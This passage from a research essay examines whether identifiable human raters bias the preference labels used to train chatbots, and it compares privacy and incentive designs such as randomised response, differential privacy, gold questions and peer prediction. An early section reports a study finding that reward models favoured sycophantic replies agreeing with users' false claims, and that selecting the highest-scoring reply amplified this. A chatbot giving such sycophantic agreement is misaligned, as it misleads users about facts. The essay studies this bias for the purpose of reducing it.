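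where *k* is larger when the developer trains harder toward the reward. The table applies this to a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give the cautious or the blunt reply about a wealth tax. The raters privately favour the blunt reply by 0.4, as before.

| Pressure in the labels | Labels favouring the cautious reply | Cautious replies after training, *k* = 1 | Cautious replies after training, *k* = 5 |
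|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 48% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 60% | 88% |

With strong training, a 20-point shift in the labels becomes a 76-point difference in the chatbot's behaviour. A pressure of 0.3 triples the share of cautious replies, from 12% to 38%, without changing which reply wins. The effect also depends on how often the chatbot gave the cautious reply before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, even the strongest case in the table would raise this to about 7%.

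These figures describe ideal training, and real training is less exact. Shapira and colleagues tested the main prediction on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave higher average scores to the replies that agreed.

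The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely to agree on the others. This supports the idea that training strengthens whatever leaning the reward model has. But that leaning may not come from social pressure. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive or share the user's mistaken belief.

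They also propose subtracting a penalty when a reply agrees with a false claim, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This is a reasonable fix for sycophancy because agreeing with a false claim is an error. But a cautious reply about a wealth tax may be what users want, so a developer can't choose a suitable penalty for caution without knowing how much of the reply's score comes from pressure.

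### An experiment that changes only identifiability

Researchers could estimate the effect of being identifiable by randomly assigning raters to two groups. In the identifiable group, the client receives each label with the rater's name. In the confidential group, the vendor keeps the names so that it can pay raters and catch fraud, but the client receives nothing that links labels to raters. Both groups have the same pay, guidelines, attention checks and screen layout, and privacy notices of equal length. Full anonymity would be a less useful comparison because it would also prevent the vendor from tracing careless work.

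The experiment needs no deception if both notices are true, which means that the client must receive the raters' names in one group and have no access to them in the other. The fairest approach would be to start with a project in which the client already sees names and hide them for half of the raters, so that the experiment exposes nobody further. Researchers can tell raters before they agree to take part that the project is comparing ways of handling their data. To avoid a demand effect, they should wait until afterwards to explain what they expected to find.

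An experiment that promises all raters they will never lose work for disagreeing with the client could find no effect even if raters on ordinary projects feel real pressure. The promise might seem kinder, but it is meant to remove a fear that Blair and colleagues consider one of the necessary conditions for sensitivity bias.

Both groups would rate the same pairs of replies. In half the pairs, the choice would depend on a value judgement, such as whether a chatbot should give an opinion on a wealth tax. In the other half, one reply would contain an error that the researchers can verify, such as a wrong medicine dose. If identifiable raters try to please a client that prefers neutrality, they should choose the cautious reply more often in the pairs that depend on values. If being identifiable makes them more careful, they should catch more errors in the other pairs.

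Being more careful could affect the value-laden labels too. On Compar:IA, each additional standard deviation of bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of a reply winning on political questions, compared with 22% across all topics in the same kind of analysis. Estimates for single topics are imprecise, however. If named raters read more closely and pay less attention to bold text, their political choices could change even if they have no wish to please the client. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing replies of similar length and formatting.

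A better test would also vary what the client wants. Suppose a company is developing one assistant for a public library, which should stay neutral, and another for a debating club, which should argue a position. If identifiable raters try to please the company, they should choose more cautious replies for the library and blunter ones for the debating club. Greater care alone would be unlikely to push the labels in opposite directions. The instructions would have to ask which reply the rater personally thinks is better, because a rater told to apply the company's guidelines would be right to choose differently for the two assistants.

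Each rater should stay in one group throughout, because someone who switched halfway might carry over habits from the first half or tire in the second. Researchers should also count how many people in each group drop out or skip political pairs, because selective refusals could change the labels, as with peer reviewers who decline to sign.

### How many raters the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the groups, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If about half of the labels favour the cautious reply, the number of independent labels needed in each group is

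*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice that splits people evenly.

Labels from the same person are not independent, because some people generally prefer cautious replies. The standard correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's labels. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 5,400 labels from 108 raters. The table shows the same calculation for other differences.

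| Difference to detect, starting from 50% | Equivalent change in rating | Independent labels per group | Raters per group, with 50 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 390 | 27 |
| 5 points | 35 | 1,570 | 108 |
| 2 points | 14 | 9,800 | 680 |
| 1 point | 7 | 39,200 | 2,700 |

An AI company could afford the five-point version. It needs about 10,800 labels in total, while NVIDIA's dataset of 40,000 comparisons required at least 120,000. It also needs far fewer people than a comparable list experiment, because researchers can see each label instead of only a count. A one-point difference could decide first place on Arena, but it is much harder to detect. Measuring it would take about 5,400 people, which is most of the workforce behind NVIDIA's dataset.

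Asking each person for more labels helps little. With 500 labels each, every group would need about 82 raters, or about 41,000 labels per group. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. If it were 0.1, each group would need about 185 raters, so researchers should estimate it in a small pilot first. The 0.25 in the formula already includes the day-to-day inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found among raters in PRISM.

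These numbers apply only if the experiment randomizes each rater separately. Randomizing whole offices would stop colleagues from comparing notices, but people in one office tend to give similar labels, so the experiment would need many offices. For raters who work alone at home, randomizing individuals is the better choice.

The sample would be large enough to find a five-point effect on value-laden pairs but not to show that this effect is larger than the one on factual pairs. That test compares two differences, each with its own error, so it would take about 12,600 independent labels in total instead of 3,140. The version with two assistants would need only 3,140 independent labels if identifiability adds five points for the neutral reply in one project and takes away five in the other, because the effects would then be ten points apart.

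### Did the raters believe the notice?

A confidential group is useful only if its members think the client can't identify them. Before the work starts, researchers could show everyone a sample of the file that the client will receive, with or without names, and ask a simple question to check that they understood it. Asking repeatedly about trust during the work could itself make raters suspicious, so the more detailed questions should wait until the end:

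- Who could find out which replies you chose?
- Which kind of reply did you think the client preferred?
- What did you expect to happen if you often chose the other kind?

The answers would show whether the conditions for sensitivity bias were present. But the researchers should not remove people who disbelieved the notice. Raters who distrust a promise of confidentiality may have different political views or worse experiences with employers, so removing them would make the two groups differ in ways that random assignment had balanced. The main comparison should include every rater in the group they were assigned to.

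The researchers can then do a second calculation to account for raters who did not believe the notices. Suppose 70% of the identifiable group and 30% of the confidential group thought the client could see their names. The notices then changed the beliefs of about 40% of raters, so a two-point difference in labels would suggest an effect of about five points among those raters (2 / 0.4). This assumes that the notices affected labels only by changing whether raters thought the client could see their names. The assumption would be false if a notice also made raters read more carefully.

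If the groups' labels turned out the same, the 95% interval would still run from about −3.5 to +3.5 points, so a small effect would remain possible. The end-of-project answers would help explain such a result. If most people in both groups thought the client could see their names, the notice would have failed to persuade them. If they believed the notice but did not know which reply the client preferred, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on a project where the client's wishes are clear.

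## Which ways of collecting labels reduce the effect, and what do they cost?

A company can try to reduce the effect of being identifiable without measuring it first. Sensitivity bias arises only when all four of Blair and colleagues' conditions hold, so a labeling design needs to remove only one. Most designs try to stop the client from finding out who gave which label. Others conceal what the client wants or remove the negative consequences of disagreeing with it.

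### Keeping names from the client

In the simplest design, a third party keeps the raters' names, checks their identities, pays them and looks for fraud, then removes their ID numbers before sending the labels to the client. A rater who clicks at random can still lose pay, which should prevent some of the carelessness that Lelkes and colleagues found among anonymous students.

The labelling vendor could do this cheaply because it already has the names. But the vendor decides who gets more work, and it may depend on one client for nearly half its revenue. Raters who fear the vendor would be safer if a separate organisation, such as a payroll company, held the names. The vendor would then need that organisation's help to investigate suspicious work, and the client would have to pay for another contract and secure database.

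Without ID numbers, the client also can't tell whether ten strange labels came from one careless rater or from ten different raters. Researchers who study disagreement lose even more, because they need many labels that they can trace to the same person.

With temporary aliases, the client would find it harder to profile raters than with permanent aliases like those on Community Notes, but researchers could compare a rater's labels only within each alias. The median rater in *Community Alignment* made 67 comparisons, so a new alias every 20 comparisons would split that person's work into four parts. Written explanations would weaken the protection, since a distinctive style could show that two aliases belong to the same person.

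The third party could also pool the labels and tell the client only that, say, three of five raters chose the cautious reply. Pooling removes no information needed to train a standard reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same chance of preferring answer A for every rater, so training needs only the number of raters who chose each answer.

Pooled counts can still expose people if the client knows who rated an item, because a unanimous count reveals what each rater chose. When 40% of raters prefer the blunt reply, a group of five will all choose the same reply about 9% of the time. The third party could withhold unanimous counts, but the client would then lose its clearest comparisons. Groups of ten would be unanimous less than 1% of the time, but would cost twice as much per item.

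Pooling also protects individuals better than it protects groups. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a language model on different regions' average answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They found that someone with access to the model had a high chance of working out which region a set of answers came from. An AI company might similarly learn that raters in one office dislike its cautious replies, and move the work elsewhere.

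All these designs fail if raters don't trust them. Bursztyn and colleagues compare promises of anonymity to "cheap talk", an economists' term for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker. Raters would have more reason to believe a third party that must pay a penalty if it reveals a name, or an outside auditor who inspects the files the client receives.

### Flipping some labels at random

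Randomised response protects raters even if the client knows who sent each label. For example, a program on the rater's computer could send the rater's true choice with probability 0.75 and the opposite choice otherwise. A client who receives a label for the blunt reply then can't be sure that the rater chose it.

The client can still estimate what raters prefer as a group. Let π be the share who choose the cautious reply and λ the share of cautious labels that the client receives. Some of these labels come from raters who chose the cautious reply and whose label the program left alone. The rest come from raters who chose the blunt reply and whose label the program flipped. Therefore

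λ = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.5π.

If 60% of raters choose the cautious reply, the client should receive about 55% cautious labels. Solving the equation for π gives the estimator:

estimated π = (λ − 0.25) / 0.5.

For λ = 55%, this gives 60%. The estimate is correct on average, but in any one sample the program may flip more or fewer labels than expected.

Dividing by 0.5 doubles any random error in λ, so the estimate's variance is about four times what it would be if the program had flipped nothing. With *n* independent labels, the variance of λ is 0.55 × 0.45 / *n*, or 0.2475/*n*. Dividing by 0.5² gives 0.99/*n* for the estimate, compared with 0.24/*n* without flipping. With 1,000 labels, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 6.

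Randomly flipping some labels is worthwhile if it makes raters candid and the bias would otherwise be large. If flipping removed all the bias, 1,000 flipped labels would give a better estimate than 1,000 ordinary ones whenever the bias in the ordinary labels was more than about 2.7 points. With 10,000 labels, the threshold falls to about 0.9 points. Randomised response is also more precise than a list experiment, which has about 14 times the variance of a direct question in Blair and colleagues' example.

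But raters may still have a reason to misreport. A rater might prefer the blunt reply but expect the client to penalise anyone whose label favours it. Choosing the cautious reply instead reduces the chance of a blunt label from 100% to zero without flipping, and from 75% to 25% with it. Misreporting therefore still protects the rater, but only half as much. The threat would be weaker if the client understood that many blunt labels came from flipping and didn't penalise raters for them.

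### How much privacy flipping provides

Computer scientists describe this protection with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. A number called ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. For a single label, the client can be at most e^ε times as likely to receive a given label when the rater made one choice as when the rater made the other. In the example, a blunt label is three times as likely from a rater who chose the blunt reply as from one who chose the other (0.75 / 0.25), so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to send the true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

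The table shows how the drawbacks of flipping grow as it becomes more protective. The third column shows how much a rater can reduce the chance of an unwelcome label by misreporting. The last column assumes opinion is evenly split.

| ε | Labels flipped | Reduction from misreporting | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flipping | 0% | 100 points | 1× |
| 3 | 5% | 91 points | 1.2× |
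| 1.1 | 25% | 50 points | 4× |
| 0.5 | 38% | 24 points | 17× |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 5 points | 400× |

Halving the incentive to misreport requires about four times as many labels, and reducing it to a twentieth requires about 400 times as many. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the need for these extra labels, because *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) shows that randomised response already achieves the best possible error rate for methods that protect each label before anyone else sees it.

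The protection also weakens when one person gives many labels. A single label is weak evidence about a rater. If the client receives one blunt label and knows that 40% of raters prefer blunt replies, it can infer a 67% chance that this rater chose the blunt reply. But over 50 comparisons, a rater who always prefers the blunt reply would send about 37 blunt labels and one who always prefers the cautious reply would send about 12, so the client could easily tell them apart.

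When a rater gives many labels, the simplest way to calculate the total privacy loss is to add up the ε values, as *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) explains. Fifty labels with an ε of 1.1 each have a total of 55, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the total at 1.1, the program would have to flip about 49.5% of the labels, and the client would need more than 8,000 times as many labels to get the same precision as without flipping. More refined calculations give a smaller total, but *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* still concludes that randomised response loses much of its usefulness when each person gives many labels. Flipping therefore works best when many raters give a few labels each, but most labelling projects ask each rater for many.

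### Training on flipped labels

Flipped labels make preferences look weaker than they are. If 90% of raters prefer reply A, a program that flips a quarter of the labels will make it look like 70%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.85. Developers can correct for this because they know how often the program flips labels, but an ordinary training method doesn't include that correction.

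Several recent papers are about better ways to train on labels made private by adding noise. The methods add the noise at different stages, which determines whom it protects raters from. Noise added on the rater's device hides the true choice from the employer. If the employer receives the true label and adds noise later, the noise gives raters no extra privacy from the employer.

*Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for raters who rank several replies to the same prompt. The rater's device lists which replies were in the top group, such as the best four of eight, adds some deliberate errors, and sends only that list. The errors mostly swap replies near the group's boundary, where a mistake does less damage, whereas ordinary randomised response is as likely to misplace the best reply as the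 fourth-best. In tests on two language models, the method performed better on average than randomised response at every level of privacy.

Teku and colleagues' method can also work without showing the developer any true labels. They train a first model on half of the flipped labels, then use its predictions to help correct the other half. With very strong privacy (an ε of 0.1), the resulting chatbots won comparisons up to 2.5 times as often as chatbots trained with randomised response alone. The models were small, with at most about a billion parameters.

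This improvement may reduce the influence of the raters' own views. At an ε of 0.1, a label matches the rater's choice only 52.5% of the time after random flipping. If the first model predicts choices correctly 60% of the time, its prediction is the better guess whenever the two disagree. The final labels in the second half would then be the model's predictions, and a rater with an unusual opinion would have no influence on them.

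Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, add noise later, during training. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. At an ε of 1.1, their method pushes the chatbot harder than usual toward the preferred reply three times out of four and away from it the rest of the time, so the average push is the same as in ordinary direct preference optimisation. The method consistently beat other private methods on models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

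A more general method, which adds noise to protect the prompts and replies as well as the labels, did much worse. Even with weak privacy (an ε of 16), a model trained this way ranked the preferred reply higher only 55% of the time, compared with 64% without privacy and 50% for guessing. Protecting only the preference labels therefore loses much less accuracy. But Jiang and colleagues' method needs the true labels, so it protects raters only from people who examine the trained model.

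*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) suggests a way for a third party to keep raters' real labels from the client. The third party would train a private reward model on the real labels, use it to choose between new replies to public prompts, and release only these artificial comparisons. But the third party would still see the real labels, and if raters had adjusted them to please the client, the artificial ones would have the same bias.

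Qi and colleagues pooled people's survey answers before flipping any, so their method doesn't hide answers from whoever collects them. Randomised response had the lowest error at most of the privacy levels they tested, but some of these levels involved almost no noise. At an ε of 9, for questions with four possible answers, it would flip fewer than one of their 1,500 training labels on average.

These papers measure how well a model learns from noisy labels, not whether noise makes people more candid. Some of the labels didn't come from people; Chen and colleagues, for example, used rankings from a reward model. The main evidence about candour comes from surveys.

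### When randomised response failed

In a survey, respondents usually have to add the noise themselves. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) tested three ways of doing this with about 6,200 Mechanical Turk workers. Workers played a dice game for a $2 bonus, and the researchers then asked whether they had cheated. In one game, players predicted the roll of a die and reported whether they were right. The researchers couldn't identify individual cheaters, but they knew that about a sixth of the predictions should have been correct by chance. From the number of people who claimed the bonus, they estimated that about 25% had cheated.

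When asked directly, only 10% of the cheats admitted it. In one version of randomised response, workers picked a hidden instruction to answer honestly, say yes or say no, and this did no better than asking directly. In another version, an acquaintance's house number determined whether workers answered the question about cheating or a harmless one. With that version, 15% of the cheats admitted it, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

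The third version, called the crosswise model, seemed to work better. Respondents get two questions at once, such as whether they cheated and whether their mother was born in January or February, and say only whether the two answers are the same. Almost 30% of cheats admitted it this way, but the method also counted about 11% of honest players as cheats. Höglinger and Jann concluded that none of the three methods was better than a direct question.

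In *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) used a simple test to detect such false admissions. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel about things that almost nobody there has experienced. Using the crosswise model, they estimated that 8% had received a donated organ and 5% had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Direct questions gave estimates of about zero. Mistakes like these may explain some of the higher estimates that earlier studies often treated as more honest.

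Besides confusing people, randomized response can make them worry that an innocent answer will look like an admission, as John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found in nine experiments reported in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. Someone who has done nothing wrong may refuse to say yes even when the coin flip requires it. If enough people refuse, the estimate can be lower than the one from a direct question, or even negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, and shrank when the researchers changed the procedure to reduce this worry.

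*Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique* (Holbrook and Krosnick, 2010) also found that respondents were unable or unwilling to follow the procedure, in a telephone survey and eight online surveys about voting. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 23% of respondents trusted randomised response to keep them fully anonymous, even though more than 79% said they completely understood the instructions. Clearer instructions alone may therefore not help much.

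Some evidence is more favourable to randomised response. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a review in which it raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average. But most of the studies reviewed could not check individual answers, so the increase could include false admissions. In studies that did check, Bursztyn and colleagues found that the method's accuracy varied widely and was poor in many settings.

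A labelling platform could avoid some of these problems by flipping labels automatically. Raters would just click the reply they prefer, so they couldn't misunderstand the instructions for flipping or refuse to follow them. They would still have to trust the program, which their employer would probably supply. If the platform takes screenshots, as Outlier sometimes does, one might show a rater's true choice before the program flips it.

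Automatic flipping would also lower agreement scores. If a rater agrees with the client 80% of the time and the program flips a quarter of the labels, the client would see only 65% agreement. If the vendor drops anyone who matches fewer than 15 of 20 answers, this rater's risk of failing a check rises from about one in five to three in four. A company that uses randomised response therefore can't also punish raters for individual labels, and if it stops punishing them, they have less need for randomised response.

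### Changing what raters are asked or told

Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the best remedy depends on why people misreport. People who fear losing money or being punished need the most credible anonymity available. Anonymity and list experiments can also help those who worry about what others think of them. For people protecting their self-image, Bursztyn and colleagues instead suggest more forgiving wording or questions about other people.

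Before asking raters to compare replies on a political topic, a platform could tell them that "people often disagree about which of these replies is better". This costs almost nothing. But the evidence on forgiving wording like this is mixed, and the wording can backfire by drawing attention to how sensitive a question is. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping it under 25 words and avoiding moral language.

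Raters might feel safer if asked which reply *other* raters would prefer, but the label would then record a guess about their colleagues instead of their own preference. That guess may be wrong, especially if everyone hides the same opinion. The answers could still help a company find out whether its raters are hiding their opinions. In earlier work, Bursztyn and co-authors asked some people what others *would say* about a policy and different people what others *truly* thought. The answers were similar, which suggested that social pressure had little effect. A vendor could ask raters the same two questions about cautious replies, without asking anyone to admit to misreporting.

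A company could also avoid telling raters which answer it prefers, which would put them in the position of the participants in Tetlock's experiment who did not know their audience's views. The vendor could conceal the client's name, leave contested topics out of the guidelines and ask for the rater's personal view. This would not suit a company that wants raters to apply its own policy, as the InstructGPT team did.

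### Checking for care without rewarding agreement

A company that stops scoring raters on agreement needs another way to catch carelessness, such as mixing in gold questions, which have known answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary comparisons. Raters who can recognise the gold questions can read those carefully and skim the rest.

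Suppose careful raters answer each gold question correctly 95% of the time. Raters who read half the items and guess on the other half would be right 72.5% of the time. If passing requires 17 correct answers out of 20, about 98% of careful raters would pass, compared with 16% of those who guess on half.

The test works much worse on contested items. If careful raters choose the cautious reply 60% of the time, raters who skim half the items would choose it 55% of the time. Twenty questions can't reliably distinguish 60% from 55%, and careful raters who prefer the blunt reply would look careless. Gold questions should therefore cover settled matters, such as which reply gives the correct medicine dose. Even on these questions, the company needs a way to correct its own mistakes when raters challenge an answer.

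Liu, Cai and colleagues used gold questions in an experiment on Prolific and paid a bonus to raters who passed. The questions revealed more about how raters were working than the usual attention checks did. But the researchers chose the questions with the help of a reward model. A company that copies this approach should have people check the questions, because a reward model that has learned a bias toward caution might assign very high confidence to one answer in a political comparison that divides people.

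*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why having experts check preference labels works poorly. Two careful people can prefer different replies, so an expert who disagrees with a rater hasn't necessarily found a mistake. It proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. A vendor might show a rater the same pair again a few days later, with the replies in the opposite order. Raters who guess would often contradict themselves, while those with an unpopular but stable preference would pass.

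Consistency checks also have limits, because people may remember their earlier choices and the repeated comparisons add to the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues found that even attentive people can be inconsistent, and that removing the most inconsistent raters made a dataset's judgements stricter. It would be safer to look more closely at raters with low consistency scores than to dismiss them automatically.

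Both papers on monitoring assume that a careless rater answers at random, and neither models a careful rater who hides an opinion to please the client. Such a rater could pass every gold question and answer consistently by choosing the cautious reply each time. Gold questions and consistency checks can help a company do without agreement scores, but they can't show whether raters are candid.

The type of bonus a company pays for good results also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing with one that rises steadily with the rater's score, and calculate how far each falls short of an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful a rater is. When the company already checks many labels, checking four times as many reduces the shortfall to about a quarter of its size with the gradual bonus, but only to a little under half with the fixed one. A gradual bonus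 might also worry raters less, since one disputed answer would cost them a little money instead of the whole bonus.

### Separating audits from pay

A company can also make disagreement less risky for raters by separating the people who read their judgements from the people who set raters' pay. An auditor could receive a label and its written explanation without the rater's name, then check whether the explanation addresses both replies. The auditor would report only clear signs of carelessness or fraud to the third party that holds the names. The client could study disagreements but couldn't use them to decide who gets more work.

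The FAU study of who can see monitoring data offers some indirect support for this separation, but nobody seems to have tested it with people who rate AI answers. It would require extra staff and a way for raters to appeal, and it would take longer to correct a rater who keeps misunderstanding the guidelines. The separation could also fail if the auditors wanted to please the same client. An auditor who thinks the client dislikes blunt replies might describe a rater's good defence of a blunt reply as careless.

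### Paying raters by comparing their answers

Gold questions can't be used for contested items, because those have no known answer. Peer prediction tries to solve this by basing each rater's bonus on how their answers compare with other people's. For example, the peer truth serum pays more for agreement on uncommon answers. Bursztyn and colleagues describe another such method, the Bayesian truth serum, as a possible solution when there is no objective answer to check. It asks people to predict how others will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If raters predict that 20% will choose the blunt reply but 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus.

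Another version tries to stop raters from earning money by all clicking the same button. It pays raters based on how often they match another rater on the same pairs of replies, minus how often the two match on different pairs. Suppose two honest raters match on 80% of the pairs they share, and the better reply is equally likely to appear first or second. On different pairs, they match 50% of the time by chance, so their average score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If both always click the first reply, they match every time on both shared and different pairs, so they score zero.

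The scheme can also reward raters for guessing what the client wants, because it can't distinguish agreement about that from agreement about quality. If both raters always choose the more cautious reply, they match on every shared pair. On different pairs they match only half the time, because the cautious reply sometimes appears first and sometimes second. Their score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the score for honest rating.

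The Bayesian truth serum has a related weakness. If nearly everyone hides a preference for blunt replies, raters won't choose them more often than expected, so nobody will earn a bonus for choosing them. Raters may also misunderstand the rules, and Bursztyn and colleagues warn that complicated incentives can make people less truthful. Peer prediction is therefore more promising for factual questions whose answers the company doesn't know yet than for political questions where the company's preferences are obvious.

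### Comparing the designs

The table's last column rates the evidence that each design makes people more candid or more careful, not the evidence that its mathematics works.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate organisation holds the names | Client or vendor can punish a choice | Extra contract; harder to investigate fraud | Good for secret ballots in Chile; untested for AI raters |
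| Temporary aliases | Client can build a profile of a rater | Harder to study disagreement | Weak |
| Pooled counts | Client can see individual choices | No data on individuals; larger groups needed | Weak |
| Randomised response on the rater's device | Employer receives the true choice | About four times as many labels if a quarter are flipped; conflicts with agreement scores | Mixed, with several failures in surveys |
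| Noise added after collection | Others could infer choices from the data or model | Less accurate training | None for candour, because the employer still sees the choice |
| Forgiving wording | Embarrassment or self-image | Almost none, but can backfire | Mixed |
| Concealing the client's preference | Raters know which answer to give | Raters can't apply the client's policy | Moderate, from laboratory studies |
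| Gold questions on settled matters | Carelessness | Writing and checking the questions | Moderate for care; none for candour |
| Consistency checks | Carelessness on contested items | Repeated work; may exclude sincere raters | Limited |
| Separating audits from pay | Disagreement can cost raters money | Extra staff; slower corrections | Indirect |
| Peer prediction | No known answer to check against | Complicated pay; can reward guessing what the client wants | Moderate for factual questions; weak for opinions |
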